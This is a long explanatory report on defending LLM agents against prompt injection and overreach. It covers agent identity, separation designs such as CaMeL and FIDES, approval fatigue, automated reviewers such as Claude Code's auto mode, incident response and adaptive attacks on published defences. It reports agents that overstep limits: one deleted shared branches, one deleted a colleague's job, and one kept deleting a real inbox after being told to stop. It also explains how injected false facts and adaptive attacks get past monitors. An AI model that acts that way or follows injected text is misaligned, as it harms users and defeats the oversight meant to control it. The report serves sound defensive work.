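Here *c* is the number of agents that each one contacts and *p* is the chance that a contact compromises the other agent. At *p* = 0.2, a compromised agent with ten contacts compromises two others on average, while one with four compromises 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. However, defences against spread can also make agents worse at working together, according to *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier study cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

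Self-copying attacks do not always spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues tried to spread an attack between agents through social media posts but never got it to a second agent in the chain.

### Whose identity should an agent use?

All these measures require systems to identify which agent is making a request. Specialists disagree about whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, with that person's permissions.

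NIST argues for a separate identity mainly for the sake of accountability. If the assistant logs in as Tom, the records show Tom doing things he may never have seen, and the retailer cannot prove who changed an order. A separate identity also lets the retailer give the assistant fewer rights than Tom has and revoke them without locking him out. Some agents have no user to log in as, because they run overnight or respond to other software. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a proposal from Huawei, also argues for independent identities.

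The opposing argument is that an agent should use its employee's account, because companies already maintain permissions for their employees. An agent with only one employee's permissions cannot open records that the employee can't, whereas an agent with broad permissions of its own can open them and may then show them to anyone who asks. Using the employee's account is also the quickest way to get an agent working on a laptop, and NIST acknowledges that many developers prefer to work locally. However, this arrangement is safe only if the agent obeys nobody but that employee, and NVIDIA's testers found agents that held one employee's credentials and answered others.

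The credential for Ana's record combines both approaches, since it names both the assistant and Tom, and the database checks the rights of each. Anthropic also thinks the answer may be to combine them. For each session, its Cowork agent receives a limited token that the company can revoke without affecting the user's login.

Naming both the user and the agent in a credential leaves other questions open. The agent may need access when its user is unreachable, a case Paul Carlton presented at the July IETF meeting. Credentials also expire, so they do not establish months later who was responsible for an agent's actions. If a shopper gives an agent a password, the shop may not even be able to tell the two apart. NIST says that work on separate credentials for consumer agents is at an early stage.

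Standards bodies have made some progress on identifying and authorising agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received over 600 formal responses to its concept paper between February and April 2026. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how existing standards can be applied to agents. The first phase will cover agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which may be the harder problem. The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and is still asking for more, according to its page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

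The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs its own credentials. It gives every agent exactly one identifier and relies on existing standards instead of a new protocol. At the July meeting, several participants supported it, but one objected that it conflated definitions and another doubted that every agent is a workload. The working group on workload identity has since adopted the draft, and a group version replaced the original in September. That version is still a draft and could change considerably.

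A separate IETF session discussed how agents should communicate. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a show of hands of 154 to 51 in favour of forming a working group, but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. The organisers intend to leave identity and authorisation to existing groups. Stephen Farrell objected that agents would have to pass very complicated permissions to one another, and that nobody has yet shown how to handle them safely.

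## The case for keeping untrusted content away from consequential actions

The credential for Ana's message gives access only to Ana's record, but text from strangers can still influence what the assistant does with that record. If the task also allows the assistant to cancel her order, a sentence hidden in a delivery note could cause it to do so. The database would accept the request because it concerns the right customer and a permitted action.

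People who would rely mainly on separation want to remove untrusted content's influence over consequential actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a consequential action. An action is consequential if it can harm the system or its surroundings, for example by leaking data or changing an account.

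Supporters of this approach share David C's doubt that a language model will ever separate commands from data. But the harness is ordinary software that controls which text reaches the model and which tool calls take effect, so developers can enforce the separation there instead.

If the text of a delivery note cannot influence the cancellation tool, an attacker cannot trigger a cancellation by rewording the note or sending 2,000 of them. The retailer does not have to recognise an attack to stop it, and the protection still holds when the supplier releases a new model. A sandbox alone cannot provide this protection, because the assistant inside it still needs access to the cancellation tool.

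### Two rules about what an agent may combine

The simplest way to apply the principle is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

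Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers through MCP. They can give an agent all three capabilities without noticing, and he describes a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three by itself. External communication is especially hard to rule out, because an agent can leak data by loading an image or showing the user a link to click. Sophos reports that agents already at work in companies often have all three capabilities. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

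Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Willison's list concerns data theft, while Meta's also covers other harmful actions. An agent that reads strangers' mail and can cancel orders, but cannot send anything out, avoids the trifecta but still breaks the Rule of Two. If a task needs all three properties, Meta allows the agent to do it under supervision, with a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

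The simplest design of the support assistant fails both tests. The retailer could remove the untrusted content by accepting mail only from known senders, but that would defeat the purpose of a support address. If it removed the private data instead, the assistant could explain the returns policy but not find a parcel. Or the assistant could write drafts for an employee to check and send. Meta accepts that arrangement but warns that a person may approve without looking, so a design that follows the rule can still fail.

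The limits from the previous section can also prevent the theft that Willison worries about, even though the assistant nominally keeps all three capabilities. If a session contains only Ana's data and the mail gateway sends replies only to Ana, a malicious message cannot obtain another customer's data. The message could still get the order cancelled, because that doesn't require leaking any data.

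### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs and apply them to ten cases, including a furniture retailer's customer service chatbot.

An **action selector** uses the model only to translate a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as sending the customer a link to her last order. The model receives the request but never the result, so retrieved data cannot influence it. A malicious user can at worst trigger an action from the approved list. But the chatbot can no longer answer questions its developers did not foresee, or explain what it found.

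**Context minimisation** protects the reply from the user's text. The model turns the customer's question into a database query, and the software then deletes the question before the model writes a reply from the results. A customer who includes a demand for a huge discount therefore cannot influence the wording of the quote. However, the reply also cannot reflect anything the customer said that the query left out. If the model passes on a free-text summary of the question, an injection may survive in it.

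In the **map-reduce** pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer. The retailer could use it to find which of 300 messages report a damaged parcel, with each model answering only yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only those answers, then combines the results. A malicious message can cause its own misclassification but cannot affect how the software treats the other 299. The pattern does not suit work that requires comparing the full text of several messages.

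**Plan-then-execute** allows more varied work. The model reads the trusted request and commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any outside content. The harness then permits only those calls. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans one call to read the calendar and one to send an e-mail to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar invitation cannot add a third call.

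Security specialists call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot change which steps the program takes. The attacker may still change what goes into a step, so the boss could receive a false schedule. Some plans also contain steps that are dangerous with the wrong inputs. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent commits to searching for files and moving them, and an injection could make it copy sensitive files to a public drive. An agent with a fixed plan also cannot change course after an unexpected result. If Ana's parcel is lost, an assistant that planned only to report its location cannot start a replacement order.

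The **dual-model** pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, prevents the planning model from reading untrusted content. This privileged model reads the trusted request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

Suppose the privileged model needs an e-mail address from a stranger's letter. It sends a request to the orchestrator, which has the quarantined model find the address. The orchestrator stores the result in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. The privileged model can then request an e-mail to the address in that variable, and the orchestrator fills it in when making the call. An injection in the letter can take over the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong address. The privileged model never reads the injected text,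 so the injection cannot take it over.

The difficulty comes when the next step depends on what the letter says. If Tom asks the assistant to handle whatever a customer wants, the privileged model cannot choose between a refund and a replacement without some information from the letter. Microsoft's FIDES, presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), can let through a tightly limited answer from the quarantined model, such as yes or no, or one choice from a list of five tasks. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, so every option must be safe to choose.

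**Code-then-execute** replaces the list of planned calls with a program that can include conditions and loops and call quarantined models. The best-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning).

### How CaMeL handles one customer message

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as combining the dual-model pattern with labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. The labels address a weakness in the pattern, which on its own protects the choice of tool calls but not the data that goes into them.

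Suppose Tom asks the assistant to answer Ana's latest message. CaMeL begins with the privileged model, which sees Tom's request and a description of the tools but not the message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might amount to this:

```
message = read_message(ticket)
order   = quarantined("Which order is this about?", message)
parcel  = look_up_parcel(order)
reply   = quarantined("Answer the question", message, parcel)
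send_reply(customer, reply)
```

The ticket number comes from Tom's request, and the customer's address comes from Ana's login. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.

Now suppose Ana is an attacker. In her message, she asks the assistant to find the order of another customer, Ben, and send his address to an outside mailbox. The interpreter fetches the message and labels it as coming from Ana and readable by Ana and the support staff. The quarantined model reads the message and follows the instructions, but it has no mail tool. It can only return a false answer, so it returns Ben's order number.

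The interpreter looks up that order. (Suppose, to test the labels alone, that the credential opens every order.) The result is Ben's parcel record, which only Ben and the staff may read. The quarantined model then writes a reply that contains Ben's address. When a program combines several values, only people who may read all of them may read the result. If *R* is the set of permitted readers, then:

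*R*(reply) = *R*(message) ∩ *R*(parcel) = {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. The retailer's policy for sending mail requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient belong to the set of permitted readers. Ana's address meets the first requirement, but she is not in the set, so the interpreter refuses to send the reply. If her message had been true, the parcel would have been hers, both sets would have included her, and the interpreter would have sent the reply.

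A stricter policy could forbid any look-up based on an order number from a customer's message. It would stop the attack two steps earlier, but it would also block every honest customer who writes in with an order number.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that CaMeL fixes the whole program in advance, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time. FIDES shows the planning model any tool result whose label is no more restrictive than what the model has already read and hides the rest in variables, so it can adapt its plan to trusted information. If the planning model opens a variable containing untrusted content, the label of the whole conversation changes and the policy blocks consequential calls.

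### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Both systems have results on AgentDojo, the benchmark Hofer and colleagues used. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, summarises earlier tests comparing CaMeL with three common defences: marking untrusted text, repeating the user's request after it and removing unneeded tools. In those tests, CaMeL was much more secure than all three, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

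Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and one fixed type of attack. The basic agent in the table has no variables or quarantined model. The attack column counts successful attacks after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. The other columns show the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed without an attack, and the average weights each environment equally.

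| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with policy | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES got its security from the policy. Without it, FIDES let through 21 attacks, about as many as a defence that only removes tools the task does not need. The variables and the quarantined model let FIDES do some of the work that the policy would otherwise have blocked, but its task completion rate was still about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

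Some of the losses occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised FIDES's score in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other losses occurred because the policy blocked tasks as intended. Several banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an agent does when an injection succeeds. A better model cannot complete those tasks unless the policy is weakened. The right steps depended on the data the agent found in 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks, so the loss in performance from separation varies greatly with the kind of work.

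Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested CaMeL independently with the much newer GPT-5.2. They ran 935 of AgentDojo's existing injections and 108 new attacks that give the agent false facts (for example, that a message came from a trusted colleague) instead of instructions. The existing injections almost never worked, even on the undefended agent, where they succeeded 0.2% of the time. But these were fixed texts, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

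The false facts succeeded in 49.1% of attempts on the undefended agent. A plan-then-execute system lowered the rate only to 40.7%, because the attacks left the plan unchanged. CaMeL's dual-model design allowed 25.0% without policies and 23.1% with its normal policies. The researchers traced the small difference to a bug that removed the "untrusted" label from values when the quarantined model extracted them. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influences the program's decisions, stopped all 108 attempts.

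The strict mode completed 36.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer shown to the user, which may have reduced the number of tasks completed. Progent, an alternative that checks tool calls against rules drawn up for the task, completed 81.4% of the tasks and let through 22.2% of the false-fact attacks.

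None of these experiments used attacks revised against each defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did, testing ten defences and five models. Some defences that restrict what the agent may do still gave protection, but several filters did much worse than tests with fixed attacks had suggested. Most of the ten were either insecure or made the agent considerably less useful. The attacks worked best when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever some document said. A system that derives its limits from the trusted request has no basis for setting them in that case. If Tom writes "deal with this customer", for example, he leaves the decision to the customer's message.

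Separation also makes systems slower. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt. CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so a plan that lacks a required approval step might run for several minutes before the interpreter blocks it. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids some wasted work by checking the whole program before the first tool call. It can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring an approval before any refund, and return a failed plan to the model with an explanation of the fault.

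### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request is trustworthy. If an attacker tricks Tom into pasting malicious instructions, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, the privileged model will write a program that carries them out.

The guarantee also does little to ensure that permitted content is true. In the example program, the quarantined model writes the text of the reply, so a delivery note could make it tell Ana to pay a customs fee at a fraudulent website. The policy would allow the reply because the program has the right steps, the mail goes to the right person and Ana may read everything in it. The retailer could require every word to come from a trusted source, but the assistant could then send only prepared texts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out the same weakness in an e-mail assistant, whose quarantined model might hide private information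 in a draft that the privileged model never reads.

False content can also lead an agent to take a harmful action that matches the user's request. Choi and colleagues showed this with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A stranger's description of a malicious software change led the agents to act as if they had already examined the code and found it harmless, so they moved to accept the change. Nothing separated the agents' records of their own actions from the stranger's text. The agents asked the user to confirm, but they based their explanation on the false record.

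Someone also has to write the policies and assign the labels. If the retailer marks the delivery-note field as trusted because it sits in the company's own database, every later step will treat text from that field as trusted too. Costa and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by marking as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, but a company does not know in advance which fields an attacker will choose. Labels that are too cautious can block harmless actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks every reply based on private notes, including replies that reveal nothing.

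Information can also escape without appearing in any message. Suppose a program sends a payment reminder only to customers who owe money. Anyone who can see whether a reminder was sent learns something about the account, even if the text is the same for everyone. Labels that follow only the data miss this leak, because the secret affects whether the reminder is sent, not what it says. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by labelling everything that depends on a decision made using secret data. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave it open in FIDES, since closing it would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read anything secret. They also exclude side channels such as response time.

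*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects more generally that agents increasingly write and run their own code, and neither CaMeL nor FIDES offers a sound guarantee for every program an agent might produce. Supporters can answer that these systems limit the form of programs on purpose. The disagreement is then about how much of agents' work can be done within those limits.

### Use in products by late 2026

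There is little public evidence that any widely used agent has fully adopted a design of this kind. Choi and colleagues conclude that current agents do not isolate trusted from untrusted data. They successfully attacked browser and coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and all three companies acknowledged the reports. Their study did not cover every product, and a company could use labels internally without announcing it.

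Parts of the idea appear in Google's Policy Engine and in Anthropic's advice on sub-agents. Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial with working code. Meta illustrates the Rule of Two with hypothetical agents instead of its own products.

The retailer could build the simpler patterns itself, because they require no access to the model's internals. Its parcel enquiries are handled in a few standard ways, so the model could be limited to choosing a prepared reply, while ordinary code looks up Ana's order from her login and fills in the details. Complaints that need a refund or an individual answer would still go to Tom.

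## The case for supervising actions and stopping them in time

Ana's complaint goes to Tom because someone has to weigh what she says against her order before deciding on a refund. Companies want agents to do more of this kind of work, which requires fairly broad access. Sandboxes, credentials and policies set limits before the work begins, when nobody knows exactly which actions will be right. A supervisor, either a person or a program, can check each action when the agent proposes it and compare it with the user's request.

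Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases, adapted from the company's incident log, in which context determined whether an action was acceptable. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have been a colleague's. An agent needs permission to delete branches and jobs to do such tasks, so a permission check might have allowed both actions.

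Sometimes the harm depends on several steps together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a report, then ask to send it to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A supervisor can recognise the problem only by knowing the user's restriction and where the report's contents came from. CaMeL's labels could also stop the transfer, but only if someone had already turned "totals only" into a policy.

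### Human approval and fatigue

The simplest form of supervision is a prompt for the user to approve an action. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command.

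Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, but people can still tire of the rest. To measure the effect, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work.

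Some prompts also give people too little information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command rather than its effect on files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, so software should be careful about treating it as a sign of trust.

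New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Instead of checking each step, they mostly intervene when something goes wrong. This takes less effort, but the user has to notice the problem before the harm is done, which is harder when commands are more complicated or several agents run at once.

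Better prompts can help people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw a plain prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. When the same facts were arranged around a sentence stating the combined consequence, they approved 24.2%, though this further improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt and 16 with the plain one. At 33 seconds each, staff would need almost two hours a day to approve the 200 parcel replies that the retailer's first repair sent to them.

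Rules set in advance could reduce the number of decisions users have to make, but users may choose to be asked each time instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of consequence. The third group blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

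### Automated review

Fatigue doesn't affect an automated reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. Anthropic began making this mode the default in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan in recent versions.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without review, because developers can inspect and undo such edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage quickly decides whether to allow an action and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons carefully about any action the first stage flags. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session,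 the software hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content it has retrieved. This partly answers NVIDIA's objection that attackers can manipulate a reviewing model, since neither a malicious e-mail nor a compromised agent's explanations reach the classifier. However, the classifier also loses some context. If the agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that job in a search or made up the name.

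Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had tried to help but gone further than the user wanted. The classifier missed nine of these (17%), though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

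Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, all of which go through review, and 10 of them are harmful. The published rates give these expected results:

- harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.83 = 8.3
- harmful actions missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7
- harmless actions blocked: 990 × 0.004 ≈ 4

About two-thirds of the blocks would be justified. But if the errors are independent, the chance of catching all 10 harmful actions is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. The share of justified blocks depends on how rare harmful actions are. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier would block about five harmless actions for each harmful one it caught.

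In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The table applies this and other published results to the same 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 8.3 | 1.7 | 4 |
| Auto mode, commands from the tester study | 8.9 | 1.1 | Not reported |
| Human testers, same commands | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |
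| Auto mode, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 3.0 | 7.0 | 316 |

The second and third rows can be compared directly. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed in the study, the testers rejected only six, so a person clicking through prompts would have added little as a second check.

The last row comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, who gave Claude Code tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope or level of risk. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. In total, 81% of harmful actions went through when the count included the file edits that auto mode never reviews. The researchers say the result reflects a different kind of work and doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result still matters for the retailer, because "deal with this customer" is the same kind of request as the tasks in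 the study.

Anthropic has improved the classifier since that test. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across attacks that Anthropic had seen and others that Apollo had held back.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks' average success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and were not revised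 for any of the models tested.

A reviewer can also judge a command by its effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in a container without network access, reports the effects to a reviewing model, and restores the earlier state if the model objects. In tests where an apparently ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, replacing auto mode's classifier with this system reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. The system blocked only 2% of harmless versions of the same tasks. Neither of the paper's test sets included an attacker who adapted to the reviewer.

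This method works only while the effects stay inside the container. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that lets the agent inspect and undo its own changes after each command. On one set of tasks, this system left slightly more harm than no review, because nobody can recall a credential once it is sent. For the same reason, the retailer has to review an e-mail before it is sent.

Companies that use auto mode still leave some decisions to people. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes and describes auto mode as one layer to use inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

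### What to log, and how to stop an agent

A supervisor who steps in late needs to know what has already happened. OpenAI lists the minimum a company should record. The examples on the right apply this list to the support assistant.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent did it and for what task | Tom; support assistant; answer Ana's message |
| Relevant context and policy | The reply may contain only Ana's data |
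| Tool action and destination | Send a reply to Ana's address |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Automated reviewer allowed the reply |
| Result and actual effect | Gateway sent the mail, with one order record in it |
| Links to other security records | Identifiers of the database query and the e-mail |

No single system holds all of this. The gateway that controls access can show which action the agent attempted and with what authority. Security software on the machine can show what state the machine was in, and the harness can help explain the purpose of the action. Investigators need shared identifiers to connect the records from all three. Logs that copy every customer's mail can become a privacy risk, so OpenAI advises keeping references and decisions while limiting and protecting the content.

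Stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. If the retailer ends the assistant's session, another service may still hold a valid token and keep using it. If the retailer revokes the database credential but leaves the session running, the assistant can still mail out the records it has already read. Responders therefore need controls for both, and OpenAI recommends making them narrow enough to halt one task without shutting down everything else.

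Telling a model to stop does not reliably stop it. Yan describes how a safety researcher had instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A working stop button ends the process or blocks its tool calls, regardless of what the model does.

### A compromised support assistant

Suppose the retailer has kept the assistant's broad access to customer records and lets it send replies without human approval. The retailer has also added an automated reviewer, full logs and an engineer on call. The incident is invented, but it follows OpenAI's four stages of stop, contain, recover and learn.

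At 10:14 the reviewer blocks a reply to Ana because it contains Ben's address. The engineer opens the log and sees that the same session has already sent Ana three replies, each with a different customer's record. She ends the session and has the mail gateway hold any unsent messages from it. She then revokes the session's database and mail credentials and confirms that both systems now reject them.

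To contain the attack, she must find out where else it could be active. She switches off the assistant's mail tool for all staff but still lets it write drafts, so the support team can keep answering customers. She also blocks the assistant from reading Ana's messages and searches the logs for other sessions that have read them. The retailer could automate some of these steps, but OpenAI would limit that to well-defined measures the company approved beforehand. People should decide what to do when an incident is serious or unclear.

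OpenAI judges an incident's severity by what the agent changed and what harm remains possible. The retailer treats the incident as serious because the assistant could open all 40,000 records, even though only three have left the company.

Recovery means repairing whatever the attack changed. The staff check for altered orders and delete any notes the session saved to memory. They cannot get the three records back, so they tell the affected customers and check whether the law requires a report to a regulator.

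Finally, the engineers reproduce the attack in the replica and add it to the regression tests. They find that the reviewer recognised Ben's address only because the reply named him. The first three replies had given addresses without names. The engineers change the harness so that it also shows the reviewer who owns each record the assistant has opened. They also replace the broad database credential with one that opens a single customer's record. The mail tool stays off until the new tests pass.

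### Thefts that look normal and activity that nobody can see

The retailer discovered this theft because the reviewer caught the fourth reply. If the reviewer had missed that one too, the logs would have contained only permitted look-ups and e-mails.

One reply is to check earlier, as Anthropic does by checking what tools return before the agent reads it, accepting some delay and some missed attacks. Another is to record the task next to each action. Looking up Ben's record is ordinary by itself but suspicious in a task about Ana, and a simple program can search for such mismatches without interpreting the e-mail.

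Neither reply helps much when the theft matches the user's request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the employee's own prompt asked for the transfer. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies" to auto mode, which includes sending code or secrets to outside parties. The classifier should refuse these actions even if the user asks for them, but it still has to recognise such a transfer. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the theft in the phishing exercise.

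Late discovery is another problem, because agents increasingly work when nobody is watching. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent ran from ten in the evening until five in the morning. If an automated reviewer misses a harmful action at midnight, staff may not find it in the logs until morning. Supporters of supervision can answer that a company does not have to allow every action overnight. The retailer's assistant could save its replies as drafts until morning.

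Isolation can also make supervision harder, because a company's endpoint security software cannot monitor activity inside a virtual machine like the one built for Claude Cowork. The company can still monitor the agent's requests as they leave the virtual machine. The retailer's database and mail gateway are outside it, so they can record every look-up and message as it happens, and the gateway can hold a suspicious reply. They cannot record which programs ran inside the virtual machine between those requests. The harness can export that history, but a quick theft may be over before anyone retrieves it.

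## Does surviving tests show that a deployed agent is secure?

The retailer marked its delivery-note leak as repaired after no private data left without approval in 300 test runs. AI companies publish similar results for whole models. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

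Specialists disagree about how to interpret such numbers. Some read a falling attack success rate as falling risk. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, for example, describes automated attacks as a way to estimate that risk. Others think the rate mostly reflects how hard and how cleverly the testers tried. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best fail to prove that it is broken.

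### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two were designed to stop jailbreaks and the rest to stop prompt injection, and they worked in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording found by an automated search.
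- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel has a model repeat a secret word while it reads suspicious text, and raises an alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

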